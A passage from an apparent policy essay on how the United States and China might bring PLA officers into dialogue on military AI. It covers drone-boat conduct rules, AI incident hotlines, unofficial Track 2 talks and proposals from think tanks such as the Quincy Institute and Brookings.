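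CNN found out about the boarding and reported it within months, but no Chinese news organisation could do the same to the PLA. If an American official gives Beijing a false account, there is a reasonable chance that somebody in the United States will expose it, whereas Washington has no such help in catching a false account from China.

### Ways to bring the PLA in

The simplest remedy is to put officers in China's delegation to the AI dialogue. Beijing would probably choose someone from the Office for International Military Cooperation, who would have experience talking to Americans but no role in commanding or buying drones. An officer from the Joint Staff Department or the equipment department would be more useful but harder to get. Even a silent officer would hear what his government was promising, and he might eventually speak up, as officers from the PLA's missile force did in the unofficial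 nuclear talks. Washington would have to bring Pentagon officials too, so that the Chinese officers had counterparts.

Military talks could take up AI without waiting for the trade officials. Officers who meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement already discuss how ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They could decide how a drone boat should identify itself, how close it may come to a ship, and what a crew should do if the boat stops responding, all without defining superintelligence. The Defence Policy Coordination Talks would be a better place to discuss decision aids. Probasco and colleagues hope the two countries could eventually agree on norms and minimum technical standards for these aids.

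But China suspends these talks when it is angry with Washington, and they move slowly. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese and American participants in unofficial talks have agreed on general guidelines for managing crises, but the official crisis working group has discussed many of them without reaching a final agreement. Chinese officers want to discuss the American policies that they think cause crises, while the Americans want to focus on what to do once a crisis begins.

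Jiang has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents, on which either side could say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Messages between the theatre command and Washington would then bypass the civilian office, but the PLA officer who answered would have no more freedom to speak. Freeman and McFarland point out that junior Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, so they wait for the leaders. The Jamestown Foundation suggests involving political commissars in crisis communication. A commissar might be able to give some of the political approval on the spot, but would presumably be just as afraid of making a mistake.

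China could also keep the civilian office and connect it to the PLA, either through a PLA liaison officer posted there or through a direct line to the Joint Staff Department's duty room. Xi would have to order the department to answer, but he would not have to reveal anything about Chinese weapons. Either link would make the route in the drone example much shorter, and this seems more realistic than expecting officials in a trade office to find the right commander in the middle of the night.

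Unofficial talks can help prepare for official negotiations. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes proposals from members of both delegations. According to Brookings, the American and Chinese teams also wrote parallel glossaries because each needed to know precisely what the other meant by shared terms. Official negotiators could use that work if they ever tried to define "control".

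Retired generals and admirals from both countries hold their own meetings, formerly called the Sanya Dialogue. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, which had passed on Chinese fears of an American attack to the Pentagon, for General Mark Milley's reassurance to the PLA in autumn 2020. This is useful evidence, but it concerns a warning the Chinese side wanted to send. A retired admiral is less likely to know about, or to mention, a fault in a new drone. After Xi's purges, serving officers may also hesitate to confide in retired colleagues who meet Americans.

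The Quincy Institute proposes combining several of these ideas in a two-level dialogue, with civilians and officers at both levels. A senior group would discuss the policies that lead to crises, a lower-level group would work on managing crises, and some members would belong to both. The institute expects the dialogue to take considerable time to set up and suggests that Washington could start with a version of its own.

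Chan has suggested beginning with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents using public information. The false report about the Chinese ship would suit this, since it is already public and involved both countries. The two sides could then rehearse an invented incident, such as the drone boat, with real officials on duty at both ends. If the civilian office in Beijing could not get an answer from the PLA, Chinese officials would find out before a real emergency. But they might refuse to take part because the Americans would find out too.
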